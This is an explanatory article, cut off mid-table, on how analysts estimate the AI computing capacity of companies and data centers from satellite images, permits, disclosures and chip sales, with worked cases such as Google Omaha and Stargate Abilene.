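# Estimating and forecasting the computing capacity available to frontier AI

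## What is being counted, and why forecasters count it

Computing capacity, or compute for short, is the amount of arithmetic that a set of machines can do in a given time. The machines that matter for artificial intelligence are AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers and use them to develop AI models and run the models for customers. The compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips that exist on a given date, worldwide or for one company. There is no public register of this stock. Most chip makers do not publish unit sales, and AI developers often keep their contracts with cloud companies secret, so analysts estimate the stock from satellite images, building permits, company accounts and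 press reports.

Forecasters count compute because it is an input to AI progress that they can measure. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and they regard that growth as a major driver of better capabilities. Forecasters can also see some new capacity coming, because large data centers take time to build. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks many of the largest sites, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a capacity of one gigawatt (GW), roughly the demand of a million American homes. Some of the capacity that developers will have in two years is therefore already visible at construction sites, whereas forecasters have no comparable advance sign of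 a new training algorithm. Governments also have uses for the figure. Pilz and colleagues mention planning electrical grids, comparing national competitiveness, and the possible use of compute as a means of regulating AI.

### The size of a training run

An AI model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it data, calculates how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole process consists of additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A frontier training run produces one of the most advanced models of its time. The largest run listed in Epoch AI's overview of its findings used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a model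 from xAI (now SpaceXAI). Newer models may well have taken more, but their developers disclose little.

FLOP are a better measure than money or time because the number of operations stays the same whichever machines perform them. Prices vary. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) allow for a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, so the same run could cost twice as much under one contract as under another.

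The number of operations depends on how fast each chip works, how many chips there are, and how long they run. Chip makers publish a peak speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). For Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, the peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. Real training runs well below the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. For illustration, an H100 at 30% utilization does about 0.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days would do about 5 × 10²⁶, the size of the Grok 4 run, though xAI may have used a quite different mix of chips and days. Thirty percent is towards the upper end of the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for the main phase of training.

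The count also depends on the number format. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is only half its 8-bit peak. With 16-bit numbers, the same 100,000 chips would do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 100 days. Pilz and colleagues state their headline speeds in 16-bit FLOP/s, while Epoch AI now uses 8-bit because it understands that most frontier training runs do. Anyone who compares an older figure with a newer one without checking the format can be wrong by a factor of two.

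### Units for chips and units for power

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be very useful, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). A total in H100e is the combined peak 8-bit speed of all the chips divided by the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of one million Google TPUv7s, which count as 2.3 million H100e because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The unit compares only peak speeds, so it can overstate how much a chip computes in practice. Nvidia's H800 counts as one H100e because its peak speed matches the H100's, but it moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for it.

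From outside a building, power is easier to estimate than chips, so much of the evidence comes in megawatts. Here the trap is that "the power of a data center" can mean several things, one nested inside another. Take a chip that draws at most 1,000 watts. Using Epoch AI's ratios, which come mostly from Nvidia's reference designs:

- The server around the chip also holds ordinary processors, memory and networking, and brings the draw to about 1,530 watts per AI chip.
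- Switches and management machines outside the server raise it to about 1,740 watts. This is the chip's part of the site's IT power, the electric power that all the computing equipment can draw.
- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses bring it to about 2,440 watts, the chip's part of the facility power, which is what the whole site can draw.

Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity, here 2,440 / 1,740, or 1.4. Epoch AI assumes 1.4 by default and 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, which tend to run more efficient buildings. Operators usually quote ordinary PUE, which is the energy a whole site uses over a period, usually a year, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Ordinary PUE is lower than peak PUE because cooling equipment has to be large enough for the hottest days and uses less power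 on other days. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025.

These figures are all capacities. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity, because machines are sometimes idle or under maintenance. This percentage is different from utilization in training, which is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that it achieves. A chip can draw most of its rated power while running at a third of that peak rate.

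Confusing IT power with facility power can change an estimate substantially. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 without saying which kind it meant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, and its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate drops to just over one million.

Computing capacity per megawatt also varies between data centers. In Epoch AI's database, the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has a fifth less power (824 MW) but a quarter more computing capacity (1,019,000 H100e). New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent chips.

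### Chips sold, working, available and training

People use "the compute" for any of four quantities, and the first and last differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The first three figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the fourth comes from the illustration above.

| Quantity | H100e at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Chips sold to date, worldwide | about 20 million |
| Chips working in data centers, worldwide | about 16 million |
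| Chips that one developer (OpenAI) could use | about 1.7 million |
| Chips in one training run | seldom disclosed; 100,000 for 100 days would match Grok 4 |

The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and when it starts working. A chip maker may book the revenue when it sells to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company has received and installed the chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first income, and later that year said it took weeks. The 16 million figure is based on a lag of one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, the working stock falls to about 12 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Three more months of delay makes this much difference because the stock is roughly tripling each year.

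The largest of the estimated drops is from the world's working chips to those OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the working stock. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology or robotics. Chip ownership is a poor guide to which developers use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably had less than half of Google's share.

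A developer then divides its chips among many jobs. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and development and inference, which means running finished models for users. Within research and development, the final training run (the one that produces the released model) takes a small part. For 2024, Denain and Wu put it at roughly $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute, or 10%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the two smaller Chinese companies they examined, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the estimates for all three companies suggest that most research and development compute spending goes to work other than final training runs.

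The 10% is a share of a year's spending, not a limit on how many chips one run can occupy. A run that took half of a developer's research chips for ten weeks would come to about 10% of the year. News coverage more often errs in the other direction, by treating a new gigawatt site as one machine for one model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a site can run many jobs at once or serve several users.

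### Counting from the sites and counting from the sales

Analysts can estimate the total in two ways. One starts with buildings and power. They find a site, estimate its IT power (often from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images), infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, and calculate how many of those chips the power can support. This method shows where and when capacity is available, and it covers buildings still under construction. It misses some capacity because sites below about 100 MW are hard to find, some places publish no permits online, and Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

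The other way is to start with the chip makers and work mostly from revenue. For Nvidia and AMD, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits reported revenue among products and divides by an estimated price per chip. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' figures. The result is close to a world total for the major makers, but it doesn't show where the chips are or whether they have been switched on. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for most of these estimates, typically a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Its estimates of a single site's IT power are similarly accurate, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

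The two methods start from different evidence, but they are only a partial check on each other because they share some data. The sales figure for Amazon's Trainium chips rests largely on the size of Amazon's data centers, which comes from the site count. The site count uses data on chip ownership to guess what is inside a building, and the 46% coverage figure is a share of the sales total. Epoch AI acknowledges the overlap and says that it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data. Agreement between the two methods is much stronger evidence for Nvidia, where company revenue supports the sales count, than for Amazon.

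### Who keeps count

Most of the public numbers come from Epoch AI, founded in 2021. It publishes its data under a license that permits free reuse, takes donations, and sells custom research and advice. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* states that OpenAI, whose capacity Epoch estimates, sponsored Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and SynMax sell their data. Sightline Climate is a market-intelligence firm. Outsiders can download Epoch's figures and redo the calculations, but they cannot do this with SemiAnalysis's data-center model. Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset partly because that model is closed to public analysis. Epoch still relies on closed sources for some figures. Its peak PUE of 1.4 is the average of two figures, one from SemiAnalysis, and its Huawei estimate for 2025 largely follows SemiAnalysis.

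Trackers also disagree about what a site is. Epoch AI groups buildings that have the same owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, and it counts only their AI chips. *Data Centers 2026*, the newsletter Data Center Richness' survey of the largest campuses, cites a SemiAnalysis figure of over 1 GW for Google's several campuses around Columbus, Ohio, of which about 500 MW serves AI. Both numbers can be right, but the choice of what to count can change which data center ranks as the largest.

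Public data on AI computing capacity is recent. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 onwards, compiled from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. They estimated that it covered 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. The largest system in it, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW. On November 4, 2025, Epoch launched its data-center database, which used satellite images and permits, whereas the earlier dataset relied mainly on reports from companies and journalists. At launch it covered 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered by then. A database of chip sales followed in January 2026. By September 16, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. A later edition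 lists 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

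## Estimating a site's power from images, permits and disclosures

Almost all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, which a data center has to remove. Most large AI sites do this with cooling machines on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. An analyst can identify and count these machines to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to combine this estimate with other evidence. Staff find a site, confirm that it is an AI data center, follow its construction in repeated images, read its permits, and collect what the companies involved have disclosed. They then choose the power figure that best fits the evidence.

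### Finding a site and confirming what it is

The first lead is usually text, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. The New York Times, for instance, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, the staff searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon campus in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

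Searching without any lead is much harder. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch's database, warns that the buildings may be too generic to pick out unless the searcher already knows the location. A large flat roof could belong to a warehouse, but a warehouse has trucks and loading areas around its edges, while an AI data center normally has cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation connecting it to high-voltage power lines.

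| Equipment | Appearance from above | Use in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling towers | Large blocks with a few big round fans on top | Number and diameter of fans give cooling capacity |
| Air-cooled chillers | Container-like boxes in rows, with many small fans | Number of units and fans gives cooling capacity |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in regular rows along the building, without fans | Count to compare with the air permit |
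| Gas turbines | Larger machines with round exhaust stacks | On-site generating capacity |
| Substation | Gray slab with boxes and cables; often indoors in China and sometimes in the Gulf | Rough check on the power that the grid can deliver |

The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply frequent, free images with pixels ten meters across, which is enough to date when land was cleared and when large buildings appeared. Analysts need pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify the equipment in the table, and 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a chiller. A recent image of that quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts tend to have a handful of sharp images of a site and many low-resolution ones from the dates in between.

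Operators install cooling units gradually, so a power estimate based on counting them depends on when the image was taken. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* records that in January 2023 one building at that Nebraska campus had four of its eventual seven cooling towers. Treating four as the final count would have made the estimate of the building's power more than 40% too low.

Images sometimes show whether a finished building is operating. At Papillion, Epoch AI took vapor from the cooling towers as a sign that the first building was running. Where there is no vapor, a thermal camera can help. In August 2026 SynMax, which sells this kind of observation, flew a drone over Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. It did so because an industry database still listed two halls there as under construction after Microsoft had declared them operational. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports warm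 heat exchangers at the first two buildings of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Warm equipment is good evidence that computers are running but weak evidence of the building's maximum power, because a half-filled building gives off heat too.

### What permits and company statements add

Backup generators usually burn diesel and pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air permit for them. The permit documents typically give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Since operators often size the generators to carry the whole site at its peak, their combined capacity is a rough estimate of facility power. Gas turbines also need an air permit, and applications can include blueprints, an address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. For example, the application for the first two buildings at Abilene includes blueprints on page 157.

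Permits are most useful for forecasting, because they can cover buildings that don't yet appear in images. In May 2026, images of Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, showed only bare ground at the sites of the fourth and fifth buildings. Two months later, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, regulators proposed to let the site add 76 main emergency generators and 24 cooling towers. The first two buildings have seven towers each, so 24 would be enough for more than three such buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects only two beyond the third. The new towers may be smaller, some may belong to the third building, or Google may be planning more than Epoch expects.

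An analyst also has to check what stage a permit refers to. A construction permit covers equipment that the operator may install, and an operating permit covers equipment already in place. For Omaha, the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 176 main generators in the construction permit and 81 in the draft operating permit. Using the construction figure would more than double the estimate of present capacity.

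Permit documents can be hard to find because they may use unfamiliar names. In Nebraska, the applicant for Google's site is Westwood Solutions LLC. A summary from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality calls the Abilene site the Longhorn Data Center and lists five gas turbines of 34.1 MW each. Its map coordinates fall on the Stargate campus and identify the site more reliably than the name does.

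Company statements often have the most precise numbers, but it can be unclear what they measure. Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI* cites Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, as giving over 200 MW for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight. The first figure works out to a little over 100 MW per building, and the second to 150 MW. Crusoe most likely gave IT power in the first case and facility power in the second, since the per-building figures differ by about the factor one would expect between the two measures.

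Company statements about construction progress also need checking. On April 21, 2025, Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this announcement with two images of the site. The foundations were unfinished in the image from April 3, and the steel was only nearing completion in the one from August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an analyst who relied on the announcement would have thought construction was months further along than it was.

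### From fans to megawatts

When nobody has disclosed a site's power or chip count, the main tool is a statistical model of cooling equipment. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked at how the heat a unit can remove relates to its type, number of fans, fan diameter and floor area, all of which are visible from above. The model predicts an air-cooled chiller's capacity from its number of fans, and there is a separate model for cooling towers.

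The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment removes along with heat from the computers. Total cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power, and the overhead between 1 and the peak PUE. For example, a building with 50 chillers that can each remove 2.5 MW of heat has 125 MW of cooling capacity. If its cooling overhead is 1.25 and its peak PUE is 1.4, it has 100 MW of IT power and 140 MW of facility power.

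The first factor in the formula is the least certain. A cooling unit removes more heat when the water arrives hotter, the outside air is cooler or its fans turn faster, and an image can't show fan speed. According to the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the conditions the operator designed the system for.

Epoch AI reports smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, it describes its estimates as near-perfect. In other cases it compared the model's predictions with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference.

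The model may be less accurate on a new site than in these results. The largest error was higher before Epoch tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the 77–118% range describes how well the model fits cases used to tune it. Some of the reference values are also estimates. For a new site, Epoch's 80% range, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, is a better guide. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

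According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can't easily extract power consumption, or the number and type of chips, from satellite images. In its guide, the federation accepts that no image of a roof can show the chips, but defends using such images for broad estimates of capacity. In its example, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, calculations from the cooling equipment gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. That range includes the published figure and rules out a gigawatt, but on its own it would be a poor basis for ranking Colossus against its rivals.

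### Google Omaha

One of the model's published successes needs a correction. Epoch AI illustrates the method with a photograph of a single building at Google's Omaha campus. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and according to the caption the model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Epoch checks this against a permit document, which states that the towers can circulate 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, so:

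144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but one seems to be for a single building and the other for two buildings. In the NDEE fact sheet, 144,480 gallons a minute is the total for 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute. By the same conversion, the seven towers of one building can remove about 106 MW of heat, half the figure in the caption.

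Epoch AI probably ran the model on all 14 towers, and the caption describes only half of them. It is much less likely that the model was wrong by a factor of two and the match was an accident, because Epoch's own entry for the campus lists each building's IT power as 79 MW. That is reasonable with 106 MW of cooling but makes little sense with 210.5 MW.

The generators also support the lower figure. At full load, the engines listed in the operating permit burn fuel at a combined rate of about 590 MW. If they turn 35 to 40% of that into electricity, a normal efficiency for large diesel engines, the two buildings have roughly 205 to 235 MW of backup power, or a little over 100 MW each.

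With Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, a building with 79 MW of IT power would have a facility power of 95 MW, and its cooling capacity should be no higher than that. Spare cooling towers or a peak PUE above the default could explain the remaining 11 MW of cooling capacity.

### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is a better test of the whole procedure because there is so much evidence. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's total power, which gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building. Instead of averaging them, it chose 147 MW, near the low end, which it judged the most trustworthy and consistent value. For eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, and the chosen value gives just under 1.2 GW.

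Some of the evidence is easy to work through, although Epoch's own six calculations may use different inputs:

- Crusoe's total of 1.2 GW, divided by eight buildings, gives 150 MW each.
- The site has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation. Their combined capacity also gives 150 MW a building, but Crusoe's plan probably determined the size of the substations, so this adds little.
- Crusoe planned up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs in each building. They come in racks of 72, and Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on AI supercomputers give a rating of 140 kW for the standard rack. That makes 97 MW of servers. Epoch multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which brings IT power to 111 MW, and a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 155 MW of facility power.

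Epoch AI trusts power estimates based on chip counts more than those based on cooling equipment, but it seldom has a chip count. At Abilene it could use both methods. The sharp images show rows of rectangular units beside the buildings, each with 24 fans, and the staff identified them as air-cooled chillers.

An earlier edition of Epoch AI's Abilene entry listed 421 MW of IT power for four buildings, or 105 MW each, which is 147 MW of facility power per building at a peak PUE of 1.4. The current edition, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), uses 103 MW of IT power per building, a figure that first came from Crusoe. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts", which is also 103 MW each.

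Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project and probably took the number from the same design, so the exact agreement is not strong confirmation. Epoch is very likely right to treat 103 MW as IT power. If it were facility power, each building would have only about 74 MW for its computers, well short of what 50,000 of these GPUs need.

Epoch AI states that the 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they could draw 294 MW. The site's gas turbines may have supplied the difference, or the buildings may have run well below their peak.

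### How the errors show themselves

The largest error that Epoch AI reports came from misidentifying the cooling equipment at Fairwater in Wisconsin. Epoch's staff saw large round fans and applied the model for evaporative cooling towers, which gave an estimate of 1.5 GW for a single building. They judged this unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled.

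In images, Fairwater's fans are easy to mistake for cooling-tower fans. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, slightly larger than those on Google's cooling towers at Omaha. But each Fairwater fan removes far less heat, because it blows air past water kept in a closed loop. A cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which carries away a great deal of heat.

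The Omaha permit implies about 7.6 MW of cooling per fan. Applying that rate to Fairwater's 172 fans roughly reproduces Epoch's wrong estimate, giving 1.3 GW, or 1.6 GW after allowing for the fans' larger area. This is another reason to think the Omaha caption miscounts the towers, because its count implies 15 MW per fan, which would have put Fairwater at 2.6 GW or more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power. The entry lists images, company disclosures and regulatory filings among its evidence, but not the cooling model.

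A careless cross-check could have seemed to confirm the mistaken figure. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant, the town where Fairwater stands. That is almost the same number, but it covers all of Microsoft's load in the town, not just one building. Two numbers that agree can measure different things, as at Omaha, so an analyst should check an estimate against the size of the building as well as against other documents.

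Amazon's standard buildings cause the opposite problem because they have no visible fans. One of them can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, yet applying the model literally would give a power estimate near zero. The error is easy to notice, since a building with long rows of generators and a substation obviously uses a lot of power, but it is harder to correct. Epoch AI treats these buildings as outside the scope of its cooling model, so their power has to be estimated from permits, disclosures and the electrical equipment. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

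Backup generator capacity can understate a site's power. It matches the computing load reasonably well at Omaha, but Epoch AI finds that it is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest sites. Abilene has a 360 MW gas plant, according to The Texas Tribune. Crusoe told the news organization Floodlight that the turbines are only for backup, although KEYT's version of the story reported that the permit allows continuous use. Assuming that this plant could carry the full load would give an estimate of 45 MW a building, less than a third of Epoch's figure. A generator total far below what the cooling equipment and the number of chips imply is a sign that it underestimates the site's power.

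A site can also have more equipment than its permits cover. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a Federation of American Scientists guide describes aerial photographs from April 2025 that show 35. An analyst relying only on the permit would have missed more than half of the on-site generation. Comparing substations at the same site gave a more accurate estimate. Two were about the same size, and the local utility had put one at 150 MW, so the guide's author inferred 150 MW for the other. The utility later put the first at 142 MW and the second at 150 MW.

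Missing permits are harder to detect because they don't produce a strange number. Permit rules differ between American states and even more between countries. Texas has a large share of the new sites, and Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reports that regulators there let AI data centers start up thousands of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review. By Floodlight's count, at least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel backup generators. Without early notice, an outsider may not learn of a project until the land has been cleared.

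This problem affects estimates of a site's present power less than estimates of its future power, because cooling units are visible once installed. For buildings that don't exist yet, the analyst has to guess from how the land has been prepared. Epoch AI expects a fourth and fifth building at Omaha because Google has cleared enough ground for them. At Fairwater, images from May 2026 showed that Microsoft had regraded one area for nine buildings in place of an earlier design, and Epoch AI revised its projection to match.

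Even when a planned expansion is well documented, a different company may end up using it. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped the expansion in favor of other locations, and that Microsoft has joined Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. Because the new buildings will stand next to OpenAI's, an analyst still using the old plan would wrongly add their 900 MW to OpenAI's total.

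## Converting power into computing capacity

An analyst who has a figure for a site's IT power can convert it into computing capacity in three steps: decide which chips are in the building, calculate how many of them the power can run, and add up their peak speeds. Most of the uncertainty is in the first step. The other two steps are arithmetic, but an analyst can misread chip makers' data sheets in two ways, each of which can double the answer.

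### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI uses these formulas:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak speed per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the maximum power the AI chip alone can draw, which the maker usually publishes. The server overhead (1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 racks) accounts for the rest of the server, and the IT overhead (1.14) accounts for the computing equipment outside it. Multiplying the two gives 1.74 watts of IT power per watt of chip power. Epoch also applies 1.74 to chips from other makers, although Google and Huawei build their servers differently. The figure 1.979 × 10¹⁵ is the H100's peak 8-bit speed in operations per second.

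If the operator has not announced which chips it is installing, Epoch infers them from what the owner had been buying, allowing for the one-quarter deployment lag. For a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200. For a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it would assume a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. This is a reasonable guess about what the owner was installing at the time, but weaker evidence about any one building, which might hold only the older or only the newer chip.

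### Two ways to double the answer by mistake

Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles their normal processing rate when at least two of every four neighboring numbers in a model are zeros. Nvidia calls this feature sparsity and normally advertises the speed with it, but most work can't use it, and as far as Epoch knows, frontier training runs don't. The 1.979 × 10¹⁵ in the formula is half the H100's advertised 8-bit speed of 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dividing a newer chip's advertised speed by the halved H100 speed gives twice the correct number of H100e.

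The name GB200 can also lead to miscounting. A GB200 is a "superchip" that combines two B200 GPUs with a CPU. A full rack, the GB200 NVL72, has 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. When industry sources write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", Epoch finds that they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. A reader who takes them to mean superchips will count 100,000 GPUs.

An analyst can catch the superchip mistake by checking the GPU count against a power estimate, because twice as many GPUs would need twice as much electricity. This check won't catch the sparsity mistake, which exaggerates the chips' speed but not their number. An analyst who makes both mistakes overestimates the site's computing capacity by a factor of four.

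### Stargate Abilene

The previous section settled on 147 MW of facility power for each of Abilene's eight buildings. The chips are GB200s, and the peak PUE is 1.4. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB200 at up to 1,200 watts and, without sparsity, 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The conversion for one building is then:

1. 147 MW / 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power.
2. 1,200 W × 1.74 = 2,088 W of IT power per GPU.
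3. 105 MW / 2,088 W = about 50,300 GPUs.
4. Each GPU counts as 5 / 1.979 = 2.53 H100e, so the building has about 127,000 H100e.

Eight such buildings have about 1.02 million H100e, almost exactly Epoch's figure of 1,019,000 for the full site. The total is 997,000 if we start from the 103 MW of IT power that Oracle's figures imply.

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch probably started from the number of chips here instead of inferring it from power. Its total works out to about 50,400 GPUs per building, a round 700 racks of 72.

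### How much the chip matters

Abilene is an easy case because its chip type is publicly known. The table below shows how much capacity per megawatt varies across three sites in Epoch's estimates. For two of the sites, Epoch had to at least partly infer which chips are used.

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
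| Google Omaha, September 2026 | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e and v7 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene, full site | GB200 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | not fully stated | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

Omaha is the clearest example, because Epoch AI puts every building on the campus at 79 MW. The first building, which opened in 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100e. The third, which Epoch believes opened around the end of June 2026, has 111,000. The third building increased the campus's power by half and more than doubled its computing capacity.

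In the projection for 2028, the fourth and fifth buildings would have about 304,000 and 401,000 H100e, again on 79 MW each. Epoch lists no chip later than the TPU v7 for the campus, but v7 was already available when the third building opened, so the projection must assume later chips that do roughly three to four times as much arithmetic per watt. These two buildings account for 78% of the capacity projected for 2028, and Google hadn't started building either of them in May 2026. The campus's projected 395 MW is therefore a much safer forecast than its projected 904,000 H100e. If Google filled both buildings with the same chips as the third, the campus would have about 420,000 H100e.

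According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e of computing capacity, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. One reason for the gap is that Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per watt than the newest American ones. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on 5–7 nm-class manufacturing processes, which are older than those Nvidia uses.

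But some of the gap comes from an adjustment for empty racks rather than from the chips. Epoch multiplies Horinger's computing capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding Horinger New Area. With full racks, the same buildings would have about 107,000 H100e, or 630 per megawatt, compared with about 510 for the first building at Omaha. Huawei's chips at Horinger therefore look roughly comparable, per watt, to what Google was installing two years earlier. The occupancy rate covers the whole district, so Huawei's own campus could be fuller or emptier.

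Capacity per megawatt at Horinger is projected to fall. A new building there could hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, and after the occupancy adjustment Epoch expects it to add about 37,000 H100e on 135 MW, or around 270 H100e per megawatt. This would bring the campus average down to 400 in early 2028.

Growth rates from Epoch AI imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the record-holding AI data centers has risen by about 40% a year. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An analyst who applied a 2024 conversion rate to a site opening in 2027 would greatly underestimate its computing capacity.

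### Which assumptions move the result

The next table returns to Abilene and keeps its facility power at 1,176 MW, or eight times 147 MW. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (GB200, peak PUE 1.4, combined overhead 1.74) | 402,000 | 1.02 million |
| H100 chips, 700 W each | 690,000 | 0.69 million |
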